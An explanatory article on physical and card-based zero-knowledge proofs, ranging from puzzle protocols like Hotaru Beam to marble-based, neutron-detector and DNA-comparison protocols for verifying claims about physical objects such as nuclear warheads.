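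In *Card-Based ZKP Protocols for Connectivity-Based Puzzles* (Miyahara, Lafourcade and Puys, 2026), Alice grows a shape one cell at a time. Every new cell must be next to one already in the shape, so the shape cannot end up in two pieces. For a tree, a connected shape without loops, the new cell may touch only one earlier cell. For a path, that earlier cell must also be the most recent one added. On a board of m × n cells, the players always go through mn steps, some of which change nothing, so Bob cannot tell how large the shape is. The numbers of cards and shuffles grow in proportion to the size of the board.

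### A full example: Hotaru Beam

The method of Miyahara and colleagues does not handle several separate shapes at once. Hotaru Beam, a puzzle from the Japanese publisher Nikoli, would require this. Circles called fireflies (*hotaru* in Japanese) lie where the lines of a grid cross, and each has a dot on its edge. The solver draws a beam from every dot along the grid lines until it reaches a firefly. Beams may not cross, branch or end at a dot. If a firefly contains a number, its beam must bend that many times. Together, the beams must connect all the fireflies.

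In *NP-Completeness and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof of Hotaru Beam*, Otsuji, Fulla and Fukunaga prove that the puzzle is NP-complete, which means that it belongs to NP and that one can translate every other problem in NP into it. They start from a version of 3-SAT already known to be NP-complete. The task in 3-SAT is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or z", holds. In this version, each clause contains either only plain variables or only negated ones, and one can draw the whole problem without crossing lines.

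Each variable becomes a group of fireflies whose beams can run in only two ways, one for true and one for false. If the variable is true, beams can reach the group from above, where the clauses with unnegated variables are. If it is false, they can reach it from below, where those with negated variables are. Each clause becomes another group, which can join the rest of the board only by sending a beam to a variable with the right value. All the fireflies can therefore be connected exactly when every clause holds.

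No fast method can solve every Hotaru Beam board unless there is one for every problem in NP, so Bob may well be unable to find a solution himself. In principle, Alice could also translate any claim in NP into a board and prove it with this puzzle's protocol.

In that protocol, the players lay out the board with a numbered card for each firefly, a "free" card on each remaining crossing point, and a border around the edge. Bob checks the cards, the players turn them face down, and Alice enters her beams one straight stretch at a time.

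For each stretch, she prepares a second row of face-down cards called a mask. It has "used" cards where the beam runs and free cards elsewhere, with a special card to mark a bend. A series of shuffles convinces Bob that the mask has the right form without revealing how long the stretch is. The players put the mask under the matching row or column of the board, which makes a pair of cards at each point. Alice shuffles each pair, takes out a free card to show Bob, and returns the other card to the board.

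If the beam passes through a free point, the used card stays on the board, and points the beam doesn't pass through stay unchanged. If the beam runs into an earlier beam, both cards in the pair are used, so Alice has no free card to show. The same happens if she tries to run it through a firefly.

Bob can count the stretches, but he learns nothing new from this when the firefly has a number, since a beam with two bends always has three stretches. If the firefly has no number, Alice adds stretches of length zero until there are as many stretches as crossing points on the board.

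The players also keep a hidden table with one row and one column for each firefly, where a 1 means that two fireflies are connected. At first, each firefly is connected only to itself. When a beam reaches its target, Alice combines the columns of the two fireflies, so that a 1 in either column becomes a 1 in the result. After the last beam, she combines columns that have a 1 in the same row, until the whole table consists of 1s. She always does this n² times for n fireflies, to hide how many times she needed. Bob turns over the table and accepts if he sees no 0. Alice can cheat when she combines two entries, but only by turning a 1 into a 0, which would make her proof fail.

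Otsuji and colleagues give no totals for cards or shuffles, but one can count the main parts from their steps. For a puzzle with 6 × 6 crossing points and five fireflies, the board and its border take 64 cards, if the border includes the corners, and the table takes another 55, not counting masks and markers. The final combining alone takes 375 shuffles, because each of the 25 rounds combines five pairs of entries and each pair needs three shuffles. Most of these shuffles involve only a few cards, but doing them all would still take a long time.

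Puzzles with simpler rules can also take a lot of shuffling. In a Nonogram, numbers along the edge of a grid show how many cells in a row or column are black. The formulas in *An Improved Physical ZKP for Nonogram and Nonogram Color* (2021) give 226 cards and at least 140 shuffles for a 10 × 10 grid.

### Real cards and imperfect shuffles

The proofs treat face-down cards as indistinguishable. In practice, a scuff could identify a card, and so could its orientation, if the back looks different upside down. Many protocols also use several copies of the same card, whose faces have to be indistinguishable too. *Card-Based Cryptography Meets Formal Verification*, by Koch, Schrempp and Kirsten, uses cards that are all different, so only the backs have to match. Two cards stand for 0 if the lower one comes first and for 1 if the higher one does.

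The proofs also assume that every permitted outcome of a shuffle is equally likely. *Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles* (Kim and Cetinkaya, 2025) examines what happens to the five-card trick if this is false. A fair cut leaves the five cards in their original order one time in five, but people asked to shuffle tend to feel that they should change the order.

Suppose Alice cuts the pile once and always moves at least one card. Bob has said no, so he knows that the cards started as RBBRB if Alice said yes and as BRBRB if she said no. If he sees one of these two arrangements after the cut, the cards must have started as the other, so he knows her answer. This happens a quarter of the time. With a milder bias, where she leaves the cards in place 16% of the time, he sees one of the two arrangements 37% of the time and can then guess her answer with 57% accuracy.

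More cuts quickly solve the problem. Even if Alice never leaves the cards in place, Bob's accuracy on those two arrangements falls from 100% after one cut to 52% after three and 50.1% after five. This assumes each cut is independent of the earlier ones, which may not be true for people with fixed habits.

A shuffle can also fail if someone follows it by eye. The random bisection cut is especially vulnerable because it has only two possible outcomes, and an observer might count the swaps. Ueda and colleagues suggest putting a separator between the two halves, fastening them with a rubber band and throwing the packet into the air with a spin. They filmed this and could not tell which half ended up on top, even in slow motion. To guard against high-speed cameras, they also put the packet inside a foam ball.

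For random cuts, they recommend the Hindu cut, in which the person shuffling repeatedly moves cards from the bottom of the pile to the top. They showed a video of it to 72 non-specialists, and 64 said they could not follow the cards. The other eight watched four more videos, and none gave the right answer for all five. This is good evidence that a casual observer cannot follow the cut, but a professional card cheat might do better.

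Researchers have therefore measured whether people can follow a shuffle. Ono and Ruangwises also cite an experiment that timed the basic operations. But nobody seems to have measured how evenly people cut the cards. Kim and Cetinkaya know of no earlier work on biased shuffles in card protocols, and they assume a bias rather than measure one.

### Players who break the rules

Many card protocols are guaranteed secure only against players who follow the steps but try to learn what they can. Koch and Walzer show how a player who doesn't follow the steps can change the result of a three-person vote with four cards. Out of sight of the others, the second voter is supposed to swap the second and third cards to vote no, or the third and fourth to vote yes. If the other two vote yes, the result is yes even when the second voter votes no. But if the second voter leaves the cards alone, the result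 is no.

To prevent this, they designed a way for Alice to rotate a pile by an amount of her choice while Bob makes sure she does nothing else. Alice puts a helper card with a different back after each card in the pile. One helper has a special face, and its position encodes her choice. The players cut the whole pile until they have both lost track, then turn over the helpers, rotate the special one to the front and remove all the helpers. Bob cannot tell how far the pile has rotated, but he knows its cards are still in the same cyclic order.

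Koch and Walzer use such rotations to build every shuffle that is uniform and closed. Uniform means that all permitted rearrangements are equally likely, and closed means that any two done in a row give another permitted one. Alice applies a rearrangement of her choice, then Bob applies one of his. If either of them picks at random, the other cannot know the combined result. Koch and Walzer prove that this method protects any protocol that is already secure with ideal shuffles of this kind, and that it increases the number of cards by only a constant factor.

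A player can also cheat before the first shuffle, for example by laying down ♣♣, which encodes neither 0 nor 1. A simple remedy is to put ♣♥ on the table in full view and then let the player secretly swap the two cards or leave them. Koch and Walzer still have to assume that nobody marks the cards or openly grabs them and turns them over.

Mistakes in the design of a protocol are another risk, and computers can help find them. Koch and colleagues wrote a program that searches through all protocols with a given number of cards and steps. They used it to check a new protocol for finding out whether both players said yes, which needs four ordinary playing cards and an average of six random cuts, and to confirm that no four-card protocol of this type can finish in fewer steps. But the search assumes that players follow the rules, and it covers short calculations rather than proofs as long as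 the one for Hotaru Beam.

### Playing a hand that nobody can see

Some recent protocols use the cards of a real game instead of cards that stand for bits. Since 2025, researchers have designed protocols that add a virtual player to Old Maid, UNO and President. The human players play its hand together without seeing its cards.

Ruangwises (2026) gives a general method for playing the lowest card in such a hand, provided all the cards in the game have different values. The players lay out every hand and the undealt cards face down in one row. Under each card, they place a label for its owner and a marker that shows whether it belongs to the virtual player. They turn the labels and markers face down, shuffle the columns, turn over the game cards and sort the columns from lowest card to highest. Then they turn over the markers one by one, starting with the lowest card, until they find a card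 that belongs to the virtual player, and play it. Finally, they turn everything face down, shuffle again and use the labels to return the other cards to their owners. The method takes two shuffles in total, plus two extra cards for each card left in the game.

The method can leak information if several cards have the same value. Suppose there are three 1s, and the first two turn out to belong to other players. If the third belongs to the virtual player, everyone learns that the virtual player had only one 1. Ruangwises avoids this leak with a separate method for sorting a hand.

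A computer could easily play the extra hand, but it could not check that the cards someone typed in were the ones on the table. Koch and colleagues see this link to real objects as a particular advantage of physical protocols and give warhead verification as another example.

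## Mathematical proof: models for claims about physical objects

Suppose Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, without revealing that number. Glaser and colleagues used this problem to explain how to compare two warheads. The bags stand for the warheads, and the marbles stand for the neutrons that a detector counts behind each one.

Their answer uses the ten pairs of equally filled buckets from the introduction. After Bob has checked nine pairs, Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the two buckets started with the same number of marbles, equal totals mean that the bags also held the same number.

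If the bags are unequal, Alice can doctor one pair of buckets to make up the difference. Bob won't detect this if he leaves that pair unopened, which happens with probability 1/10. Fisch and colleagues analyse a version with two pairs, where the soundness error is 1/2.

### A leak at the edges

The random marbles hide Alice's number well but not perfectly. Suppose each bag holds at most 10 marbles and Alice picks a random number from 0 to 999 for the buckets. Any total from 10 to 999 is equally likely whatever the bags hold, so Bob learns nothing from it. But if he counts 4 marbles, the bag had at most 4 in it, and if he counts 1,006, it had at least 7. Whatever the true number, ten of the thousand possible totals reveal something about it, so Bob learns something 1% of the time.

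In general, if the bags hold at most n marbles and the random number is below N, Fisch and colleagues prove that the leak is at most ε = n/N. Their simulator plays the game with empty bags, and no test can distinguish its totals from the real ones with an advantage of more than ε. They call a protocol with this weaker guarantee an ε-knowledge protocol.

A larger N reduces the leak but never removes it, and the leak adds up over repeated sessions. With the numbers above, Bob has a 63% chance of seeing at least one revealing total in 100 sessions. He is unlikely to get that many sessions with marbles, because pouring out the bags uses up the evidence. A warhead is still there after a measurement, so an inspector could ask to measure it again.

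### Four buckets instead of two

The leak comes from the smallest and largest totals. A counter that goes back to zero after its highest value, like a car's odometer, would prevent the leak. Glaser and colleagues had proposed detectors that keep only the last three binary digits of the neutron count, so that 5 plus 4 gives 1 instead of 9. If such a counter starts at a random value, every final value is equally likely.

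The number of marbles in a bucket doesn't wrap around to zero, but Fisch and colleagues found a way to get the same effect. In their version, each bag holds fewer than N marbles.

1. Alice prepares k sets of four buckets. For each set she picks a random number r from 0 to N − 1. She puts r marbles in each of two buckets and r + N in each of the other two, and seals all four.
2. Bob chooses one set to leave sealed. He opens the others and checks them.
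3. Alice secretly keeps whichever pair from the sealed set will bring the total to between N and 2N − 1. She destroys the other pair.
4. Bob decides at random which bag goes into which of the two remaining buckets.
5. Alice pours in the marbles, and Bob checks that the totals are equal.

Take N = 8 and two bags of 5 marbles. If r is 6, the buckets hold 6, 6, 14 and 14. Alice keeps the pair with 6, and the total is 11. If r is 2, the buckets hold 2, 2, 10 and 10. The pair with 2 would give only 7, so she keeps the pair with 10, and the total is 15. The table gives the totals for every r, for bags of 5 and bags of 3 marbles.

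| Random number r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total with 5 marbles | 13 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Total with 3 marbles | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Both rows contain each total from 8 to 15 exactly once, so Bob is equally likely to see any of them, whichever number is in the bags.

In general, let a be the number of marbles in each bag. For any total t from N to 2N − 1, Bob sees t only when r = t − a if t is less than N + a, and only when r = t − a − N otherwise. Exactly one of the N possible values of r therefore leads to t, so every total has probability 1/N. A simulator can run the game with empty bags and get the same distribution, which makes the protocol perfectly zero-knowledge.

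Bob must not see which pair Alice keeps. If he knew she had kept the emptier pair and then counted 11 marbles, he could work out that at most 7 were there before, so the bag held at least 4.

To cheat with bags of 5 and 3, Alice needs a pair of buckets whose contents differ by 2, say 4 and 6. She succeeds only if Bob leaves that set sealed (probability 1/k) and then pours the bag of 5 into the bucket of 4 and the bag of 3 into the bucket of 6 (probability 1/2). The soundness error is therefore 1/(2k), or 1/20 with ten sets. If she doctors more than one set, Bob is certain to open one of them.

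### A total that is always 100

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes a later version by Glaser's group that needs no random numbers. Alice knows how many marbles are in each cup, and fills each bucket in advance with 100 minus that number. Bob chooses which cup goes into which bucket, and both totals should be 100. He learns nothing, because he already knew what he would see.

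If the cups hold 5 and 3, Alice can prepare buckets with 95 and 97 and hope that Bob pairs them so that each total is 100. Half the time he pairs them the other way and counts 102 and 98. Alice then fails the test and also reveals that the cups differ by 2. The physicist John Finney called this a "nice twist", because a host who tampers with the preparation risks exposing classified information.

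An honest host who makes a mistake runs the same risk. Philippe and colleagues state that, in general, zero knowledge is guaranteed only if the prover follows the protocol and the claim is true, and soundness is guaranteed only if the verifier follows the protocol. For a host worried about a misaligned object or a misplaced detector, they suggest adding a commitment step before the two sides look at the result.

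They also point out that a host with many identical objects doesn't need to repeat the test on each one. To compare 25 objects with a reference, the host prepares 26 sets of detectors (or buckets), and the inspector assigns them at random. If one object is a fake, the host escapes detection only if the one doctored set is assigned to it, so the inspector has about a 96% chance of catching the cheat.

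### What the proof covers

Fisch and colleagues wanted to prove physical protocols secure as rigorously as cryptographers prove digital ones, so they split each protocol into two layers. The physical layer is what people do with real objects. The logical layer replaces each action with a command to an imaginary clerk who keeps perfect records. For example, when Alice seals a bucket, the clerk stops telling anyone else how many marbles are in it.

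The marble model has eight commands. A player can create a bucket with a given number of marbles, seal it, unseal it, combine it with another, count its contents, hand it over, send a message, or force a bucket open. The clerk announces every command, including forcing a bucket open, because real players can watch each other. A verifier who wants to avoid being caught will therefore not force a bucket open.

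The proof then compares this game with an ideal one, in which a trusted third party counts the marbles and announces only whether the numbers match. An outside observer chooses what goes into the bags and sees what both players report at the end. The protocol is secure if, for every way of cheating in the real game, some way of cheating in the ideal game looks the same to this observer. Ran Canetti developed this test, called universal composability, for digital protocols. A protocol that passes it stays secure when it is used as part of a larger protocol.

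The proof covers every strategy the players can build from the eight commands and assumes that real buckets allow no other actions. If Bob can estimate the number of marbles by lifting a sealed bucket, the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the game he is playing.

In the digital version of the ideal game, the prover must give the third party the secret solution, because finding it could take too much computing. In the physical version, the third party needs only access to the object, which it can measure directly. Unlike the Sudoku proof, a physical proof therefore doesn't have to show that the prover knows anything.

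Philippe and colleagues define perfect and statistical zero knowledge by comparing what the inspector would observe for any two objects that have the claimed property, without using a simulator or a third party. The totals in the two rows of the table above have the same distribution, so the four-bucket protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge. The original marbles game is at best statistically zero-knowledge, and only if N is large enough for the number of sessions.

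These definitions are easier to apply to an experiment, since one can measure two objects and compare the results. But they describe only the observation and don't list what a dishonest verifier might do to change it. *Signature for Objects*, which deals with the related problem of signing a physical object, is closer to the layered approach because it treats each physical action as a query to a black box.

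### From marbles to neutrons

To compare two real objects, Fisch and colleagues replace the buckets with neutron detectors, such as the bubble detectors that Glaser and colleagues had proposed. The host prepares k sets of four detectors by privately exposing them to a neutron source, which gives them starting counts of r and r + N as before.

For each set, the inspector tosses a coin. On heads, the inspector examines the starting counts. On tails, the inspector picks a random angle, and they place one detector from each pair behind each object at that angle and turn on the neutron source. The host then hands over the pair whose counts lie between N and 2N − 1, and the inspector checks that the two counts are equal.

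After k rounds, the soundness error is at most ((1 + β)/2)^k, where β is the probability that two different objects give the same count at a random angle. A cheating host does best by leaving the detectors alone, and then passes each round if the coin lands heads or the inspector picks an angle at which the fake gives the right count.

If β is 1/2, the host's chance of passing falls below 1% after 17 sets. If β is 0.9, the chance is still about 42% after 17 sets. The proof gives the formula but not the value of β, which depends on the fake and on the physics of the measurement. If a fake looks right from every angle, β is 1 and no number of rounds will expose it.

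The exact version also assumes that identical objects give identical counts. Real counts vary by chance, so the inspector has to accept small differences. Fisch and colleagues allow for this, but the inspector then learns the size of the difference. N must also be large enough that the inspector cannot mistake two very different counts for similar ones.

Another weakness is that the host has to choose which pair to hand over. To do this, it must either know in advance what every detector will count at every angle or handle the detectors after the measurement, when it could tamper with them.

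In an appendix, Fisch and colleagues avoid this with a counter that shows only the remainder after division by N. The host supplies the counter, because an inspector's device might secretly store the full count. The inspector therefore has to check that the counter is accurate. In four rounds out of five on average, the inspector measures the starting counts with a separate device, adds random amounts, and checks that the host's counter shows the right remainders. In the other rounds, the inspector adds random amounts and then uses the counter to compare the two objects.

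A counter programmed to hide a difference between the objects will sometimes give a wrong answer in the tests. The soundness error is ((4 + β)/5)^m for m pairs of detectors. With β = 1/2, it takes 44 pairs to get the error below 1%. The method also assumes that the host cannot control the counter remotely once the inspector has it.

### Proving that two DNA samples differ

The same framework covers claims unrelated to weapons. Fisch and colleagues consider a suspect who wants to prove to the police that their DNA does not match a crime-scene sample, without revealing anything else about either profile.

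The protocol is based on the blind taste test in which someone proves they can tell Coke from Pepsi. The police secretly choose one of the two samples, and a forensic team working for the suspect says which it is. If the samples have different profiles, the team always gets it right. If the profiles are the same, the team can only guess, and it will probably guess wrong within a few more rounds.

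The police could cheat by handing over a third person's DNA and learn something from the test's answer, just as someone could by slipping Sprite into the taste test. The full protocol prevents this with seals.

1. Both sides prepare a test tube of each sample. The team puts a seal with a random, unforgeable pattern on each tube, and the police cover the seals.
2. The police secretly pick a tube and hand it over.
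3. The team opens the tube without uncovering the seal, analyses the DNA, and commits to an answer.
4. The police uncover the seal. If it is not one of the originals, the team stops without revealing its answer.
5. Otherwise the team opens its commitment, and the police check the answer against the seal.

The proof assumes that samples from one person are always indistinguishable, which is a strong assumption for DNA from a crime scene. If the crime-scene sample were degraded or contaminated, a guilty suspect's team could recognise it by its condition and pass every round.

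The method also works for a whole village. With 400 residents, the team receives 401 shuffled tubes and has to find the one from the crime scene. If a resident's profile matches it, the team fails at least half the time.

Fisch and colleagues adapt the buckets to prove that two people are parent and child. A DNA profile is a list of lengths, measured at places where a short sequence repeats a different number of times in different people. The laboratory cuts out each repeating stretch with a little extra DNA on either side. Choosing the amount of extra DNA at random masks the length, just as the random marbles mask the contents of a bag.

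However, people have two copies of most of these stretches, one from each parent. Adding the same amount to both hides the lengths but not the difference between them. A father and son can avoid this problem by comparing their Y chromosomes, since each of them has only one. Other pairs of people would need a device that detects only one of the two lengths.

### Watching through glass

These protocols need seals because the verifier handles the objects. In what Fisch and colleagues call a public observation proof, the verifier instead sits behind a glass screen, watches the prover work, and sends instructions. The verifier cannot break a seal or swap a tube, so the protocol depends much less on the threat of being caught.

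In one example, the suspect proves that their DNA contains at least one variant missing from the crime-scene sample. The proof uses the 13 places in the genome that US forensic laboratories then compared. A combination consists of one variant from each place. If the suspect has a variant that the sample lacks, the number of possible combinations rises by at least half. Drawing several combinations at once multiplies this advantage.

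The police then name a random target. The suspect's team must show a combination that a mathematical function, fixed beforehand, maps to that target. If the suspect has a new variant, there are enough combinations to reach every target. Otherwise, the combinations reach at most half of the targets. The team masks the lengths it shows and uses an ordinary digital zero-knowledge proof to convince the police that the combination fits.

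This protection takes a lot of laboratory work. If the crime-scene sample has two variants at all 13 places, the formulas require 15 sets of 26 test tubes, or 390 tubes, for one run. A guilty suspect would still pass that run half the time.

Any digital zero-knowledge proof can be converted into one where the verifier sends only the results of coin tosses. Fisch and colleagues don't know whether every physical protocol can similarly be converted to run behind glass. The digital conversion computes on the verifier's messages, and nobody knows how to do that when a message is a physical object such as a test tube.

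### Devices for a single use

Every protocol so far relies on a trick suited to one property, such as adding marbles to a count. An electronic device could measure almost anything, but both sides would have to trust it. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the inspector could supply an information barrier and never get it back. The host uses it in the inspector's presence and commits to the results without revealing them. The host can then test the device or take it apart, and reveals the results only once satisfied that it worked as agreed.

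The device shows only pass or fail, but a rigged one could still leak secrets through a series of results. For example, it might fail every item whose mass is above some value, revealing information that the host never agreed to share. The host therefore examines the device before the inspector learns anything.

*Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2015) proves that two parties can use disposable circuits to compute any function of their physical inputs, with neither learning more than one bit beyond the result. A disposable circuit is a cheap, single-use device that nobody can look inside and that the parties can destroy completely after use. The theorem extends to larger groups and doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard to solve.

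The extra bit comes from a weakness called input-dependent abort. A cheating party can make the protocol stop if the other side's secret has a certain property, and then see whether it stops. One bit may not matter, but a cheat who could test a new property at each of 20 inspections would get 20 bits, enough to narrow a quantity down to one part in a million. The host would probably become suspicious, though, if inspections kept stopping.

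The other drawback is that the host must trust the hardware. In the marbles protocols, nobody records the secret number, but a circuit that can compute anything has to take in the secret data. The host must be sure that the circuit cannot send the data anywhere and that none of the data survive its destruction. The theorem assumes both conditions, and engineers would have to build hardware that meets them.

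### Proofs over a distance

In all these protocols, the verifier goes to the object. *Virtual Proofs of Reality* (Rührmair, 2014) describes how a distant prover could prove a physical fact over a digital line, without secret keys or a trusted sensor. For a proof of temperature, the verifier makes a chip whose responses depend on its temperature and on tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy. The verifier secretly records the chip's responses to random inputs at many temperatures, then gives the chip to the prover. Later, the verifier sends some of those inputs. Correct responses show that the chip is at the claimed temperature, but they don't show the temperature of anything else in the room. The paper also describes proofs that two objects are a certain distance apart, or that someone has irreversibly altered an object. *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation*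 (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reports laboratory tests of the optical and electronic versions.

In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments* (2023), Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues extended the idea to a whole room. They put 20 rotating mirrors and some empty drums in a steel container and measured how radio waves travelled through it at different mirror settings. Moving a drum by about 1 mm changed the response detectably. A neural network trained on a million responses could not imitate the room well enough to fool the verifier. They estimate that a network trained on 11 million responses could, and that the prover could collect that many in about eight weeks. Monitoring stored warheads for years would therefore take more mirrors.

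Physics can also help to prove mathematical claims. In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) used the speed of light to stop two provers from coordinating their answers, much as police question suspects in separate rooms. The provers claimed to know how to colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Each prover was next to a verifier, 60 m from the other pair, and had to answer before a signal could cross the gap. A signal takes 200 nanoseconds to do so, and the slowest answers took 192 nanoseconds. About half a million rounds, completed in one second, reduced the chance of successful cheating to at most e^−100. This limit does not depend on any encryption being secure.

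That bound applies only if the provers don't share entangled quantum particles, which can make their answers agree more often than ordinary planning could. Alikhani and colleagues thought that their protocol probably survived this attack but could not prove it. Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it vulnerable and, in *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security*, prove a different protocol secure against entangled provers. In theirs, one prover commits to the colours of all the points, and the other reveals the colours of two points that a line joins. They ran it over a distance of 300 m, on a graph of the same size, in 0.22 seconds. They estimate that the earlier protocol's remedy for entanglement, which adds a third prover, would have taken about 10,000 years.

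## Simulation and laboratory test: comparing objects with preloaded neutron detectors

The proofs about neutron detectors do not determine β, the probability that a fake gives the same count as the genuine object. β cannot be derived from a theorem because it depends on what neutrons do inside the object. A group at Princeton University has studied this in simulations since 2012 and in the laboratory since 2015, and has changed how it hides the counts during that time.

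### Counters that keep three digits

The 2012 design by Glaser and colleagues sends a beam of neutrons through a closed container and counts those that come out the far side. The neutrons have an energy of 14 MeV (million electronvolts), enough to pass through several centimetres of metal. Thick or dense parts of the object let fewer neutrons through, so the counts from an array of detectors form a radiograph. Since a warhead's radiograph is secret, the detectors keep only part of each count.

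Suppose a detector registers 137,531 neutrons. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about its square root, here 371. Written in binary, the count has 18 digits. The last nine add up to at most 511 and are mostly noise, while the first few could reveal the design. Glaser and colleagues keep three digits in between. In effect, the counter advances one step for every 512 neutrons and returns to zero after eight steps. If it starts at zero, it completes 33 cycles and stops at 4.

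Before the inspection, the host sets two arrays of 22 × 22 detectors to the same random values from 0 to 7. One array goes behind the reference item and the other behind the inspected item. The inspector may examine both arrays, since each by itself shows only random numbers. To compare them, the inspector treats the values as points on a circle and measures the shorter distance between them, so 7 and 0 are one step apart. The differences are small everywhere if the objects match, but a patch of larger differences appears if part of one is missing.

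In this example, the counts for two identical objects would differ by at least one step at more than half of the detectors, so the inspector has to judge the whole pattern. A fake that shifted one count by exactly 4,096 would go unnoticed at that detector, but it would be very unlikely to shift all 484 counts this way.

Glaser and colleagues tested the idea with MCNP, a program that follows simulated neutrons one at a time through their random collisions. They modelled a simplified pit, the plutonium core of a weapon, in a steel drum lined with fibreboard. They compared it with three fakes: a pit with 800 g of the plutonium removed, one of plutonium dioxide with the same mass of plutonium, and one of lead. For the pit with plutonium removed, they simulated 10 billion neutrons. The results for all three fakes differed clearly from those for the genuine pit.

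These results are images without error rates, and the counters were hypothetical. A real counter would probably be electronic, and each side could then suspect the other of tampering with it.

### Bubbles instead of electronics

The next version, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013), in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, uses bubble detectors, which have no electronics. The detectors used in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, by Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), are glass tubes of gel with about 4,000 droplets per cubic centimetre. The liquid in the droplets is above its boiling point but has not boiled. A fast neutron can make a droplet boil and expand into a bubble about six times as wide. The bubbles stay in place, and their number is the neutron count.

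The detectors are tubes of gel, so a host would find it hard to hide a switch in one, and an inspector could not use one to record the measurement secretly. They don't respond to gamma rays or, at room temperature, to neutrons below 1 MeV. The inspector chooses the detectors from a larger batch and can take the others home to test them. Ten minutes under high pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, so after an inspection the inspector can also reset some of the detectors and expose them again to check that they work.

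Bubbles add up over several exposures, so the host can put some into a detector beforehand. This is the preload. The two sides first agree on a number Nmax, the count that a detector would reach with nothing in the beam. The host knows from its own measurements how many bubbles the reference item will add at each position, and preloads each detector with the rest:

preload = Nmax − expected count

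The preloads form the complement of the reference item's radiograph, like a photographic negative. If the inspected item matches, every detector ends up at about Nmax, and the image is as flat as if nothing had been in the beam. This works like the marbles game in which every total is 100. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) presents this form of the protocol.

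Suppose Nmax is 1,000 and the reference item lets through enough neutrons to produce 600 bubbles in one detector. The host then preloads that detector with 400. An identical item brings the total to about 1,000, while a fake that lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles brings it to about 1,100. The standard deviation from chance is about √1,000, or 32 bubbles, so the fake's total is about three standard deviations too high at this one position. If Nmax were 5,000 and everything else rose in proportion, the fake's total would be about 5,500 and the standard deviation about 71 bubbles, which would put the fake about seven standard deviations too high.

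The preload must be kept as secret as the radiograph, because an inspector who knew it was 400 could work out the 600. The host therefore covers the detectors until the exposure is over. The old bubbles must also look exactly like the new ones. If they changed with age, the inspector could count them separately at the end.

### Why the inspector assigns the preloads

A host with a fake could preload 300 bubbles instead of 400 to make the total correct. As with the marbles, the host must therefore also supply a preload for the reference item, and the inspector decides which preload goes with which object.

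| Inspector's assignment | Total behind the reference item | Total behind the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored preload on the fake | 400 + 600 = 1,000 | 300 + 700 = 1,000 |
| Doctored preload on the reference item | 300 + 600 = 900 | 400 + 700 = 1,100 |

The host gets away with the fake half the time. With new preloads in each round, its chance of passing five rounds is 1/32.

The inspector's random choice doesn't help against a host who splits the difference and preloads 350 bubbles in each detector. The totals are then 950 and 1,050 whichever way the inspector assigns the detectors. Each total is 50 away from 1,000, which is not convincing evidence at one detector because chance typically shifts the count by about 32. The same discrepancy over many detectors or repeated tests is convincing, and Philippe and colleagues rely on repetition to expose this strategy.

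### How often a cheating host escapes

Philippe and colleagues calculate the host's chances when an inspection covers n objects, including one reference item. The host supplies n sets of preloads, and the inspector assigns them at random. Here β is the highest probability that an object passes with a preload that doesn't match it.

Suppose s of the objects are fakes. If the host doctors more or fewer than s sets of preloads, at least one object will get the wrong set, however the inspector assigns them. The host then escapes detection with probability at most β.

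If the host doctors exactly s sets, they might all end up with the fakes by luck. The probability of this is 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s objects out of n. Otherwise there is a mismatch, and the host again escapes with probability at most β. Its total chance is at most

1/C(n, s) + (1 − 1/C(n, s)) β

The host does best when C(n, s) is smallest. Since the reference item is genuine, s is between 1 and n − 1, and C(n, s) is smallest at either end of this range, where it equals n. The bound on evasion is therefore

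1/n + (1 − 1/n) β

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Philippe and colleagues think this may be enough to deter a host. Presenting nine fakes is no riskier than presenting one, so they assume a cheating host would present nine.

The bound somewhat overstates the host's chance of cheating successfully. A wrong assignment always creates at least two mismatches, because a genuine object gets a doctored preload and a fake gets an honest one. If the two results are independent, β² can replace β, which lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.109. Even without this improvement, three independent rounds lower it from 0.19 to 0.007.

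In other ways the bound is optimistic. It assumes that every preload matches either the genuine object or the fake, which leaves out the compromise preload of 350. It also uses the value of β for the beam energy and viewing angle that best expose the fake. Philippe and colleagues assume that every fake has such a combination, but the inspector doesn't know which one. If a fake looks right from most angles, one round at an angle chosen blindly will miss it more often than the formula suggests.

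Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely for an honest host. If a genuine object fails by chance 5% of the time, a host with ten of them has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in each round. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on when to retest an object.

### Why the total reveals nothing

The preload makes the average total the same for every object. The protocol is zero-knowledge only if the random variation around this average is also the same.

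Neutrons set off bubbles independently and at a steady rate, and only a tiny fraction of those that cross a detector do so. The number of bubbles therefore follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Suppose the preload has mean a and the exposure has mean b. The probability that they add up to t is

Σ (e⁻ᵃ aᵏ/k!) × (e⁻ᵇ bᵗ⁻ᵏ/(t − k)!) = e⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ (a + b)ᵗ/t!

where the sum runs over k from 0 to t. The right-hand side is again a Poisson distribution, and it depends only on a + b. A preload of 400 and an exposure of 600 give the same distribution as a preload of 750 and an exposure of 250. As long as a + b is always Nmax, the inspector learns nothing from the total. The simulator is a beam with no object in it, since empty detectors exposed to the whole beam give totals with the same distribution.

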